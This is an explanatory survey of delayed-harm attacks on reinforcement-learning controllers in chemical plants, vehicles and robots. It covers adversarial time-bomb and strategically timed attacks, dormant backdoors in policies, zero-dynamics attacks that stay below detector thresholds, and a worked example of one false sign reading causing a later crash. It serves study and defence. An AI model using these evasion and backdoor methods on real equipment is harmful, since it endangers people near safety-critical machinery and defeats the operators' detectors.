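# Delayed-harm attacks on reinforcement-learning controllers in safety-critical equipment

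## What is a reinforcement-learning controller, and where is one used?

A controller is the component that turns sensor readings into commands for equipment, such as how far to open a valve or how hard to brake. Engineers have traditionally written the rule for choosing those commands. In reinforcement learning, a program finds the rule by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical score after each one, and adjusts the rule until the scores are high. Reinforcement-learning controllers now operate parts of a few chemical and gas plants. Others have flown aircraft and steered robots, mostly in tests.

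Reinforcement learning is vulnerable to attack. *The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) dates the first reports of attacks on deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, to early 2017. Many attacks make a controller misbehave immediately. In a delayed-harm attack, the attacker interferes at one moment or plants a flaw before delivery, but the damage comes later, when the equipment may have looked normal for some time.

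### Learning to hold a water level

*Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes a test of reinforcement learning on a training rig at Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of plant control systems. A pump lifts water into the highest of three tanks, and the water drains through the middle tank to the lowest, then back to a reservoir. The task is to keep the lowest tank 30% full by adjusting one valve at the top. This is difficult because water takes time to reach the lowest tank, so an operator who waits for the level to look right before closing the valve has already let in too much.

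The *state* is how the rig really is at a given moment, including water still on its way down. The *observation* is what the sensors report: here, three tank levels, two flow rates and the valve's position. Every two seconds the controller chooses an *action*, which is to leave the valve alone or to move it by 1 or 3 percentage points in either direction. It then receives a *reward*:

R = 0.1 × (30 − |L − 30|)

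L is the level of the lowest tank, in percent. The reward is 3 when the level is at the target, 2 when it is ten percentage points above or below the target, and 0 when the tank is empty. The designers specified only the result they wanted. The formula contains nothing about valves, so the program has to learn how to achieve that result.

A controller that chased only the next reward would do badly on this rig, because an action takes many steps to show its effect. Training therefore aims at the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

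G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a reward 20 steps away (40 seconds on this rig) counts for about 36% as much as an immediate one. The rule that assigns an action to each observation is the *policy*, written π. Many training methods find a good policy by estimating the value of each action, Q, from a relation that links one moment to the next:

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

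The value of taking action a in state s is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′. As this calculation is repeated over many trials, the value of an early action comes to include the distant reward it made possible.

Each trial on the rig began with the lowest tank empty and lasted 200 steps. After 30 trials, about four hours in all, the policy had learned to open the valve fully at the start and begin closing it before the level reached 30%, without being programmed to anticipate the rise. It did this reliably only when the controller received four sets of readings per step instead of one. With single readings, the level averaged 26.6% and varied by about 12 points, probably because one set of readings does not show whether the water is rising or falling, so the observation omits part of the state.

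The better policy settled within 82 seconds, compared with 208 for a conventional controller. The comparison slightly favors the policy, because it received all six measurements while the conventional controller received only the lowest tank's level. Once settled, the conventional controller stayed closer to the target, at 29.96% compared with 31.4% for the policy.

Action, state and observation form a *closed loop*. Moving the valve changes the water, which changes the next readings, which determine the next move. A wrong action therefore changes the state from which every later decision starts. Delayed harm depends on this property, especially when the equipment can reach a state from which no action will save it.

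### Fixed after training, or still learning

Industrial reinforcement-learning controllers usually learn in a simulator, because practising on real equipment can be dangerous. An untrained controller can drain a water tank 30 times without doing harm, but its mistakes could cause a fire in a column full of flammable hydrocarbons. *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (Huang, Huang and Zhu, 2021) divides the process into training, testing and execution. Training replaces the design work of classical control, in which experts build a mathematical model of the equipment and then design the controller from it.

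Engineers can freeze the policy at the end of training. A frozen policy always gives the same response to the same observation, or the same odds over actions if it chooses partly at random. A false sensor reading may cause a bad action that affects the equipment, but it does not change the policy. A controller that keeps learning in use continues to adjust its policy based on experience, which helps when pumps wear or the feedstock changes. However, an attacker who can feed it false experience may alter its behaviour long after the false signals have stopped.

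A "frozen" policy is rarely permanent, because engineers retrain policies and install new versions. These changes can be hard to follow from outside, as a chemical plant at Yokkaichi in Japan, described further below, shows. In its March 2023 announcement, Yokogawa (2023) said that the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant, and counted this as a sign of robustness. Yokogawa's later customer account, *"A world's first" is now routine*, reports that a new version started work in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. Both statements may be true if they refer to different shutdowns. The version matters for security because a test of one policy provides little evidence about its replacement.

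### Why a PID controller is readable and a network is not

The conventional controller on the water rig was a PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Yokogawa (2023), in a February product announcement, traces the design to Nicolas Minorsky in 1922. It starts from the error e, the gap between the target value (the *set-point*) and the measured one, and computes its command u as a sum:

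u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes the three numbers K₁, K₂ and K₃, each of which has an understandable effect. For example, doubling K₁ doubles the immediate correction for a given error. Where one loop is not enough, plants add advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and supplies set-points to the PID loops beneath it.

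A neural network passes the observation through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of numbers called weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function. A small network with the rig's 24 readings as inputs, two layers of 64 units and five possible actions has 6,085 adjustable numbers. No single number represents an instruction such as "close the valve early". Each one affects the response to a great many observations, and its effect on any one response depends on the other numbers. An engineer can inspect every weight and still have to run the network to learn what it will do. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, lists this opacity among the reasons why operators struggle to detect and locate a weakness.

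The opacity comes from the neural network, not from reinforcement learning itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers* (2021) reports experiments on a physical system in which the trainable policy was itself a PID controller, so training produced a few readable numbers. *Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Effective PI Controller Tuning* uses a similar design for a water tank, where a learning algorithm adjusts the two-term controller that moves the water. Such designs leave far less room for hidden behaviour. Many critical loops involve no learning at all. According to *Water level control of nuclear steam generators using intelligent hierarchical autonomous controller*, classical controllers of the PID family are still widely used to regulate the water level in nuclear steam generators.

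### What an attacker could know and reach

Researchers classify attacks partly by how much the attacker knows about the controller. An attacker with *white-box* access has the controller's internals, including its weights, and can calculate which change to an observation will produce which action. An attacker with *black-box* access knows none of this. *Grey-box* access means partial knowledge, such as knowing the training algorithm but not the finished weights. Definitions vary between papers. According to Behzadan and Munir, a 2017 study by Sandy Huang and colleagues classed an attacker who knew the algorithm and its settings as black-box, and found that attacker more effective than one who knew neither.

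Keeping a controller's design secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute on the same task, develop an attack against it and try that attack on the real target. In Behzadan and Munir's early experiments on game-playing networks, more than 70% of the altered inputs made for one network also worked on another. The attackers in those experiments knew the reward and could practise in the same game. An attacker outside a refinery would first need a reasonably accurate simulation of the refinery, even if they already knew how its controller worked.

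Most experiments also set a limit, called the *perturbation budget* (ε), on how far the attacker may alter an observation. A small budget represents an attacker who wants the false readings to pass for real ones.

According to Behzadan and Munir, an attacker can interfere with a controller's surroundings, sensors, reward, stored experience and actuators, which are the valves, motors and other parts that carry out commands. In industrial practice, an attacker can also interfere with the simulator and the finished model.

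| Point of attack | What the attacker changes | Example on the water rig |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | The real conditions around the equipment | Extra water from a second pipe |
| Sensors | The observation, while the state stays the same | A false level reading |
| Actuators | The command on its way to the machinery, or the machinery's response | A valve that moves further than ordered |
| Reward | The score during training | A formula that favours the wrong level |
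| Training data | The record from which the policy learns | Altered entries from earlier trials |
| Simulator | The behaviour of the practice environment | Simulated tanks that drain too fast |
| Delivered model | The finished policy or the software around it | A substitute policy with a hidden response |

The surroundings, sensors and actuators stay exposed for as long as the equipment runs. The reward, training data and simulator matter only during learning, which ends before delivery if the policy is frozen. Learning can involve several organisations. A diagram in PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) shows the steps for one commercial product. The customer supplies two years of process history, software uses deep learning to build a simulator from those data, the agent trains in the simulator, and engineers install the resulting model at the site. An error in the plant's old records could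 therefore carry over into the simulator and affect how the trained model controls the valves.

For vehicles and robots, the "sensors" row is a simplification, because a camera image usually passes through other neural networks before the controller makes a decision. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers and traces how misidentifying an object at that stage leads to an unsafe plan and then an unsafe movement.

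Research covers these points unevenly. In 2021, Huang and colleagues found that most studies falsified signals, while few jammed them or attacked actuators. In 2025, Wu and colleagues still found relatively few attacks on actions and rewards. The small number of studies on actuators is not evidence that actuators are safe.

### Where learned controllers are at work

A policy is commonly used in one of three ways. It may command the actuators directly, propose set-points within fixed limits for conventional control loops to reach, or only plan, for example by picking a path for another system to follow. An attacker who fools the policy gains most when the policy commands the actuators directly, although harmful set-points can also do damage.

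The best-documented cases of direct control are in chemical plants, though almost all the documents come from Yokogawa and its customers. Yokogawa's algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), is related to the one in the water-tank experiment. At Yokkaichi, ENEOS Materials uses it on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Existing automation could not manage two of the column's valves, so operators moved them by hand. The policy now sets both valves. It learned in a simulator, and operators then typed in its suggestions for a time before it took over.

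Yokogawa (2022) announced a first run of 35 days and concluded that the technique was safe to apply in a real plant. ENEOS Materials officially adopted it after almost a year of further operation, and Yokogawa reported that it used 40% less steam than manual operation had needed to hold the level. Yokogawa's later account describes the controller as a routine part of operations, with separate safety instruments in place and ordinary control available if staff stop the AI. The trial did not include deliberate interference, so these results don't show how the controller would respond to it.

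During the 35 days, operators called their manager to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They have since grown comfortable with it, which is reasonable after a year of good results, but may also mean that odd valve movements no longer alarm anyone.

At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated FKDPP agents directly control acid gas removal, which removes carbon dioxide and poisonous hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) reported that the use of steam and of amine, the chemical that absorbs these gases, fell by 10% to 15%. The agents were running in October 2025 while a detailed evaluation continued, so the deployment was somewhere between a trial and routine operation.

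The technique is also becoming an ordinary product. Yokogawa began selling a version of CENTUM, its main plant control system, with AI functions as standard on 19 November 2026, according to its *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). An automated news digest, Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), adds that FKDPP models run inside the same field controller as the ordinary PID loops. It also reports that more than 30,000 CENTUM systems have been installed since 1975. This indicates the size of the possible market, but very few plants are publicly known to run a learned policy.

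FKDPP differs from most of the controllers that researchers have attacked. It is a kernel method, as its name indicates, so it estimates values by comparing the current situation with stored examples, whereas deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network. Behzadan and Munir cite tests on two small simulated tasks in which agents built on radial basis functions, a similar technique, withstood altered observations better than deep networks did. These tests don't show how FKDPP would respond to an attack in a gas plant, but they are a reason not to assume that attack results from deep networks apply directly to Yokogawa's systems.

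Much of what vendors sell as industrial AI is not a reinforcement-learning controller. The "AI agents" that Emerson (2026) introduced for power and water plants in July analyse alarms and recommend actions, while operators stay in control. In December the company added language-model features to its simulation and refinery-planning software and presented them as help for engineers (Emerson, 2026). Neither announcement describes a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

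The best-known example of set-point control outside process plants is in cooling. Google and DeepMind said in 2018 that a learned system was choosing cooling settings in Google's data centres, and that the local control system checked each choice against the operators' limits. DeepMind later tested reinforcement learning on cooling systems in two commercial facilities. Automated cars generally use learning for perception and planning, and a conventional controller then turns the planned path into steering and braking. Much of that learning imitates recorded human driving, and companies publish little about how much they used reinforcement learning to develop the software now on public roads.

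Reinforcement-learning controllers are still mostly experimental in flight. From December 2022, the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA let learned agents fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots aboard. In October 2025, a team at the University of Würzburg used a network trained in simulation to turn a small satellite, InnoCube, in orbit. The University of Zurich's racing drone Swift, which beat three human champions, used a policy that set the target thrust and rotation rates while a conventional inner loop ran the motors. Learned controllers are closer to everyday use in legged robots. Boston Dynamics sells a four-legged robot, Spot, and in 2024 described a learned policy that adjusts the inputs of Spot's model-based controller, which then computes the joint commands.

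## How can interference now cause harm later?

A *trap* is a deliberate change to a controller, its inputs or its surroundings that causes harm only after a period in which the equipment stays within its safety limits. A change counts as a trap only if the harm would not have happened without it. For example, feeding a controller one false reading that leads to a flood ten minutes later is a trap, but forcing a valve open and flooding a room at once is not.

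*Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) introduced and tested the *time-bomb attack*, which alters the observation at one moment so that an action changes a chosen number of steps later. The paper compares this method to the traps that players set for each other in games. Changing an action on schedule is only part of setting a trap, because the changed action may do no damage.

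### How a trap differs from other attacks

An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has altered, often very slightly, so that a neural network gives a wrong answer. The error usually comes at once, as when an altered camera image hides a pedestrian and the car fails to brake in response to that false input. In a trap, the controller may take the harmful action in response to a true input, because the earlier interference changed the state of the equipment, the controller's memory or the policy itself. An attacker can use the same mathematical technique to cause an immediate error or to set a trap.

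Jamming blocks a signal or buries it in noise to cause general disruption, which normally lasts about as long as the jamming does. It can also have very little effect. In *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012) dropped 90% of the sensor messages in a water-tank rig with a conventional controller, and the water levels hardly changed. The controller reused the last reading it had received, which was still roughly right because the levels were steady.

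A trap most closely resembles a logic bomb, which is malicious code that runs when some condition is met, such as a date. A programmer can find a logic bomb by reading the right lines of code, but a trap made with one false reading adds no code, and every program involved works as its authors intended. A backdoor falls between the two. It has a condition and a response, as a logic bomb does, but an attacker can store both in a network's weights, where nobody can read them as instructions.

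An attacker could use any of the points of attack listed earlier to set up harm that occurs later. Surveys don't usually sort attacks by timing. Wu and colleagues, for example, sort them by target.

### States from which no action helps

Equipment can enter an *unrecoverable state*, in which no available action can prevent harm, well before the harm occurs. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from a curb. The car will hit the curb however hard it brakes.

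Engineers find such states by *backward reachability*, which starts from the harm and works back. Let F be the set of failure states, such as every state in which the car is touching an obstacle. The next step adds each state from which every available action leads into that set, and the calculation repeats until it finds no new states:

R₀ = F

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {s : every action leads from s into Rₖ}

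If a state is in Rₖ, failure follows within k steps whatever the controller does. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls such states k-irrecoverable. For example, suppose a car can only brake, and is moving at speed v with maximum deceleration b. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, a distance that quadruples when the speed doubles. Its state is irrecoverable if the gap to the obstacle is smaller than that distance.

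Real equipment also faces wind, slippery surfaces and other drivers. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Park and Tu, 2026) uses a worst-case definition, in which a state belongs to the set if, whatever the controller does, some possible disturbance leads to failure within a given time. This definition suits security because an attacker may choose the disturbance. It also makes the set larger, since it includes states from which the equipment would recover under ordinary conditions.

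The robotics term for this idea is "inevitable collision state", which *Inevitable collision states* defines as a state from which a collision eventually occurs no matter what trajectory the robot follows. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, imagines a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. Once inside, it may have no way to avoid a crash, even though the nearest wall is still some distance ahead. The plane is also in an unrecoverable state if it cannot avoid entering the cave, so the point of no return lies outside the cave.

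LaValle adds that no practical method could accurately determine whether a state lay in this region. Exact methods divide the space of possible states into a grid, which becomes unmanageable as the number of state variables grows. Park and Tu instead train a neural network to approximate the answer. For complex equipment, neither the operator nor the attacker is likely to know exactly where the region's boundary is.

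*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a *dead end* in reinforcement learning as a state from which a bad outcome is certain, possibly after many more steps. The paper shows how to find dead ends with the ordinary value function Q. The program receives a reward of −1 for a bad outcome and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. The negative of an action's value is then the lowest probability of a bad outcome achievable after taking that action. If that probability is 1 for every action, the state is a dead end.

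This version is useful because real systems are rarely certain to stay safe or certain to fail. An attacker can do damage by raising the lowest achievable risk from 1% to 40%, without making failure certain. Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. They estimated that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients had reduced the chance of survival, some of them as early as 24 hours before death. Because the estimates came from past records, they could not be checked by trying different treatments, but they show how long a harmful action can precede its result.

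The time between a system becoming unrecoverable and the resulting harm depends on the equipment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assumes that this time is fairly short, so a controller that plans far enough ahead can avoid both the unrecoverable state and the harm. This assumption is reasonable for a car, where the gap is a few seconds, but would be riskier for a large chemical process that takes hours to respond.

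### Why most disturbances die out

A false reading does not necessarily cause harm later, because a well-designed closed loop corrects the resulting error just as it corrects the effects of a gust of wind. Suppose the loop shrinks any error to 0.9 of its size at each step. After 50 steps, 0.9⁵⁰ of the error remains, or about 0.5%. If the false reading moved a tank level by two percentage points, the level would then be off by about a hundredth of a point.

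If the error instead grows by 10% a step, it is 117 times its original size after 50 steps. The *Lyapunov exponent*, λ, describes both cases with one number:

(difference after t steps) ≈ (initial difference) × e^(λt)

A negative λ means that paths from two slightly different starting points converge, and a positive λ means that they separate. For the shrinking error above, λ is about −0.105.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this number for learned policies in seven simulated tasks. They trained policies with three common methods, shifted the state by a ten-thousandth of a unit and followed the result for 1,000 steps. In the three simple tasks, which involved moving a point or balancing a pole on a cart, two of the methods produced policies that brought the shifted path back to the original one. The third method, Dreamer V3, produced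 mildly chaotic motion even in these tasks. In the four tasks with a simulated body that stands, walks or runs, the two paths separated under all three methods. In one walking task, changing the torso's angle by 0.0005 degrees clearly changed the motion after about 50 steps.

A change in motion does not always cause harm. In the chaotic tasks the paths stayed within a limited region, and a walker that steps with its left foot instead of its right is still walking. But some of the shifted runs earned much less reward. Young and Pugeault reduced the chaos by penalizing it during training, which suggests that it depends partly on how engineers train the policy.

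According to these results, interference in a stable loop fades before it can cause harm. It lasts in a chaotic loop, but an attacker would find its eventual effect very hard to predict.

### Four ways an effect can last

An attacker can get around the stable loop at a branch point, where a small difference decides between two quite different paths. A delivery robot that meets a pillar, for example, can pass it on the left or the right. If one false reading tips the choice to the right, the controller will then correct every small deviation from the right-hand path, so the stability that normally removes an attacker's influence preserves it. Timing matters, because the effect of the same false reading ten metres earlier would have faded before the robot reached the pillar. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks on game-playing agents varied widely with the starting state, and suggested that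 an agent far from any hazard is harder to push into failure.

Memory in the controller can also carry an effect forward. Even in a PID controller, the integral term adds up past errors, so a false error stays in the sum until later ones cancel it. A policy that receives its last four readings together keeps a false one for four steps. *Recurrent* networks, which pass some internal numbers from each step to the next, can retain information for longer. In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (2019), a few internal units of a backdoored network reacted to a trigger in a way that never appeared in a clean network, and the researchers conjectured that those units kept track of the trigger after it had gone. *BACKDOORL* (2021) puts the memory of a widely used recurrent design at hundreds of steps at most, with a gradual decay. At ten decisions a second, 300 steps is half a minute.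 A stored setting lasts until something overwrites it, and a controller that still learns in use can carry the effects of false experience in its weights for months.

Physical effects accumulate more slowly, as when heat builds up, deposits narrow a pipe, or metal weakens a little each time it bends. A controller that does not measure these changes cannot correct them. If a small change makes a valve reverse direction one extra time every ten seconds, it adds 8,640 movements a day. Each movement is harmless on its own, so the attacker needs a change that persists, such as an altered setting.

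A dormant backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into the policy before delivery and that stays unused until its trigger appears. Nothing has to persist in the control loop in the meantime. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes backdoors that activate only after a particular sequence of actions, for example by an opponent in a game, and otherwise leave behaviour normal. A backdoor can stay dormant for as long as the policy is in service, and restarting the equipment does not remove it.

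An attacker can combine these. A false reading might change a stored setting, for instance, and the setting might then wear out a pump.

### A car with the wrong speed limit

Consider a car that reads speed-limit signs, stores the latest limit and drives at that speed. It is cruising at 20 m/s (72 km/h). It can brake at 5 m/s², and its sensors detect obstacles up to 50 m ahead. Ignoring reaction time, it needs this distance to stop:

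v²/2b = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m

It can therefore stop for any stationary obstacle with at least 10 m to spare.

An attacker now causes one false reading, which resets the stored limit to 24 m/s (86 km/h). Every later reading is true, but the car passes no other speed-limit sign, so nothing replaces the false value. The car speeds up to 24 m/s and continues normally. This 20% increase in speed lengthens its stopping distance by 44%, to 24²/10 = 57.6 m, which is 7.6 m further than it can see.

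Some time later, a stationary obstacle comes into view 50 m ahead. The car detects it correctly and brakes as hard as it can. Its speed on reaching the obstacle is

√(24² − 2 × 5 × 50) = √76 ≈ 8.7 m/s

which is about 31 km/h. It has taken (24 − 8.7)/5 ≈ 3.1 seconds to get there.

| Moment | Time before impact | Speed | Distance to obstacle | Can braking still prevent the crash? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
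| False reading sets the trap | Seconds to many minutes | 20 m/s | Far out of view | Yes |
| Speed passes 22.4 m/s | Seconds to many minutes | 22.4 m/s | Far out of view | Yes, but only if the car slows down before it can see the obstacle |
| Last chance to brake | 3.4 s | 24 m/s | 57.6 m | Only just |
| Obstacle comes into view | 3.1 s | 24 m/s | 50 m | No |
| Impact | 0 s | 8.7 m/s | 0 m | No |

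The harm became unavoidable about a third of a second before the car could have detected the obstacle, so a controller that waited for evidence of danger would always have acted too late. Earlier, a genuine speed-limit sign or a comparison with a map would easily have corrected the false value. A rule that kept the car below 22.4 m/s, the highest speed from which it can stop within 50 m, would have prevented the crash even if nobody had noticed the false reading.

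The example leaves out steering and reaction time, which both matter on a road. If the car can steer around the obstacle, fewer states are unrecoverable. Reaction time makes more states unrecoverable. A half-second delay would use up the whole 10 m margin of the car at 20 m/s and raise the impact speed of the car at 24 m/s to 14 m/s.

Some production cars store signs in roughly this way. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from well-known brands. They parked each car, showed it a genuine sign at the roadside for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. All three models that could read speed limits displayed the limit every time, even after a one-second showing and a 60-second wait. Only one of the two that could read stop signs stored them.

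This kind of memory makes it easier to get a car to register a false sign and harder to hide a real one. A false sign needs to register only once while it is in range, but hiding a real sign has to work the whole time, because the car remembers a single correct detection. The researchers tried 30 combinations of car, sign and published hiding technique, and 28 failed completely. They did not try false signs on the cars, and they recorded what appeared on the display, not how fast a car would then drive. The tests therefore support the storage step in the example above but not the whole sequence.

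### Deferred harm with a conventional controller

The braking example does not require reinforcement learning, and control engineers have known about delayed and hidden attacks on conventional controllers for years. The best-known kind is the *zero-dynamics attack*. Some plants can move internally in ways that barely affect their sensor readings, and engineers call these motions the plant's zero dynamics. An attacker who can alter the actuator commands can excite such a motion. As *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* (2025) explains, the internal state can then grow without limit while the measured output follows its intended course.

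Teixeira and colleagues demonstrated this on their rig, which had four tanks but only two sensors. A conventional controller ran the pumps, and a separate detector compared the readings with a model of the plant and raised an alarm if they differed too much. About 25 seconds after the attack began, one tank was empty, but the detector's error signal had risen only slightly and was still below the alarm threshold. The alarm came shortly afterwards, when a pump reached its limit and the motion was no longer hidden.

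The attacker in this experiment needed an exact model of the plant and control over the commands to both pumps. The attack also requires a plant in which the hidden motion grows. In other plants the motion shrinks at each step, like the error in the stable loop above, and the attack has little effect. Researchers have since developed versions that need only an approximate model of the plant, according to *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior*.

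A zero-dynamics attack also differs from a time-bomb attack in that the attacker must keep interfering until the harm occurs, rather than sending one false signal and relying on the controller's later actions to cause it. In both attacks, the readings look acceptable for a time while the equipment moves towards failure.

An attack can be concealed without being delayed, as another test on the rig shows. The researchers replayed old readings from one sensor while water drained out of a tank. The detector never raised an alarm, but the loss began at once, so this was not a trap by the definition used here. An operator watching the control screen might not be able to tell a concealed attack from a delayed one.

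### What an attacker gains and loses by waiting

Most simply, delaying the harm gives an attacker time to get away. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a self-driving truck full of explosive fuel to crash five seconds later. A remote attacker benefits instead by interfering for less time, since a single false reading gives a detector only one chance to catch the attack, rather than the many it would get from continuous false data.

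Delay also makes an attack harder to trace. Investigators of the crash above would find that the car obeyed its stored speed limit, detected the obstacle as soon as it could and braked correctly. If the recorder kept only the last 30 seconds, the stored limit might be the only false data in it. Investigators could reasonably blame a misread sign, which also happens without an attack. A longer delay allows more innocent explanations and makes it more likely that the relevant records no longer exist.

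Equipment can also pass inspection after an attack that could cause harm later. An engineer who stopped the car after the false reading would find working sensors, sound brakes and an unaltered policy. A dormant backdoor can escape detection for longer, since the controller can behave normally in every test that does not include the trigger.

For the attacker, the main drawback of delay is that the harm becomes less certain. The attacker in the braking example could not choose when an obstacle would appear, or whether one would appear before the next speed-limit sign. A longer delay also leaves more chances for something else to cancel the effect. If there is a 2% chance at each step that another car, an operator or a new reading cancels it, the effect survives ten steps 82% of the time but 50 steps only 36% of the time. Zhao and colleagues note that a single wrong action does not usually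 disrupt an agent seriously, so even if the attack changes an action at the intended time, it may do no serious harm.

An attacker who predicts further ahead also needs a better model of the equipment. In a loop where differences grow by 10% a step, the attacker's errors grow at the same rate, so a 1% mistake about the starting state makes a forecast useless well before step 50. Because the victim's network gradually loses track of the trigger, *BACKDOORL* keeps the delay as short as possible by training the hidden behaviour to make the victim lose quickly.

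A backdoor whose trigger the attacker controls avoids much of this uncertainty, because the attacker can wait for months and then choose when to activate it. However, someone or something has to present the trigger, which gives investigators another event to look for.

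## What have experiments with delayed attacks shown?

Researchers have altered a single image and thereby changed what a game-playing agent does several steps later. (An *agent* is a learned program that acts in a game or simulation.) Researchers have not shown that an attacker can choose the later action or make it cause damage at a chosen time. Zhao and colleagues first reported the main evidence, an experiment on two video games, in 2019. In most related experiments, the attacker interferes repeatedly, so the harm does not have to outlast the interference.

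### Choosing when to attack and where to lead the agent

In early 2017, Sandy Huang and colleagues attacked game-playing agents by altering every image the agents received. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, objected that constant interference is easy to detect and that much of it achieves nothing. In Pong, a video version of table tennis, a wrong move does no harm while the ball is far from the paddle, but it can lose the point when the ball is about to arrive.

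Their *strategically timed attack* uses the agent's own policy to find the moments that matter:

c(s) = (probability of the most preferred action) − (probability of the least preferred action)

If the policy rates all actions about equally in state s, c is close to 0 and the choice hardly matters. If the policy strongly favours one action, c is close to 1. The attacker alters the image only when c reaches a threshold, so that the agent takes the action its policy rated lowest.

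Lin and colleagues tested this on five Atari games, with agents trained by either DQN, which estimates the value Q of each action, or A3C, which learns the policy directly. Attacking 25% of the steps, on average, lowered the score as much as attacking all of them. Each pixel changed by less than 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the attacker needed white-box access, because calculating c and the alterations requires the network's weights.

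The same paper introduced the *enchanting attack*, which tries to bring an agent to a particular state after a set number of steps. The attacker first trains a model to predict how the screen will change after any series of actions. A planning program uses this model to test 2,000 possible series, keeps the 400 that end closest to the target state, generates new ones like them, and repeats. The attacker then alters the current image so that the agent takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result, and plans again from the new state.

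The attack worked more than 70% of the time over distances of up to about 40 steps in three of the five games. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the model's predictions were less accurate. An attacker planning a long delay would have the same difficulty with any equipment whose surroundings are hard to predict.

In the enchanting attack, Lin and colleagues steered the agent continuously, altering an image at every step on the way to the target. This makes the attack less like a trap than its name suggests. They picked the targets by taking random actions from the starting point and recording where the game ended up, so the targets were reachable but not necessarily bad for the agent.

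A year later, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, replaced the target state with a lasting goal. They trained a second neural network to slightly change every image a Pong agent saw, so that the agent would aim the ball at the middle fifth of its opponent's side instead of playing to win. Without the attack, eight agents that had learned to win at Pong each hit this zone about 100 times in 40,000 frames. Under attack, they hit it about as often as agents trained from scratch to aim there.

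The attacker again needed the victim's weights, at least while training the second network, and the same game to practise in. If the operator updated the agent, the attacker had to train again. "Long-term" here describes the attacker's goal. The attacker kept interfering for as long as the effect lasted.

### Predicting an agent by watching it

Zhao and colleagues gave their attacker much less knowledge and access. The attacker has only black-box access, doesn't know the training method, and can't practise in the environment where the agent learned. It can watch an agent play, and it can alter the current observation but not the earlier ones that the agent has stored. The agent's policy is frozen.

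The researchers recorded 500 games played by a DQN agent and used them to train a predictor, a neural network of a type common in machine translation. The predictor uses the agent's recent actions and its recent and current observations to predict either the agent's next action or its next ten. The researchers did this for Pong, Space Invaders and Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

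| Game | Accuracy for the next action | Accuracy for the next ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 93% | 83% |
| Space Invaders | 86% | 82% |
| Pong | 97% | 97% |

These figures are high for an attacker who has only watched, but they describe normal play, which an attack disrupts. When Zhao and colleagues attacked agents repeatedly, the attacks became less effective over time. The researchers suggested that the agents had entered situations that the recordings did not cover, where the predictor was unreliable. A delayed attack has this problem from the start, because the attacker has to predict what an agent will do after being pushed off its usual path.

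### One altered image

In the time-bomb experiment, the attacker altered the observation at step t and tried to change the action n steps later. In symbols, the attacker looked for an alteration δ such that

âₜ₊ₙ ≠ aₜ₊ₙ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

where a is the action the agent would have taken and â is the one it takes after the attack. The budget ε was 0.3.

A black-box attacker cannot calculate δ from the victim's network, so Zhao and colleagues calculated it from the predictor. They worked out which way to shift each pixel to make the predicted action at step t + n less likely. They used two standard methods for this. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts the pixels in one move, while projected gradient descent (PGD) uses several smaller moves and recalculates the direction after each. They then showed the real agent the altered image once and left all later images unaltered.

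The attacks targeted two agents that the predictor had not learned from. One used A2C, a close relative of A3C, and the other used Rainbow, an extended version of DQN. Using different agents made the test harder, because an attack had to carry over from one kind of agent to another. The table below gives the percentage of attempts that changed the action, averaged over 20 runs. The last column is the plain average of the nine delayed results.

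| Game | Victim | Method | No delay | Delay of 1 to 9 steps (range) | Delay of 1 to 9 steps (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | A2C | PGD | 68% | 50–76% | 65% |
| Pong | A2C | FGSM | 61% | 52–70% | 62% |
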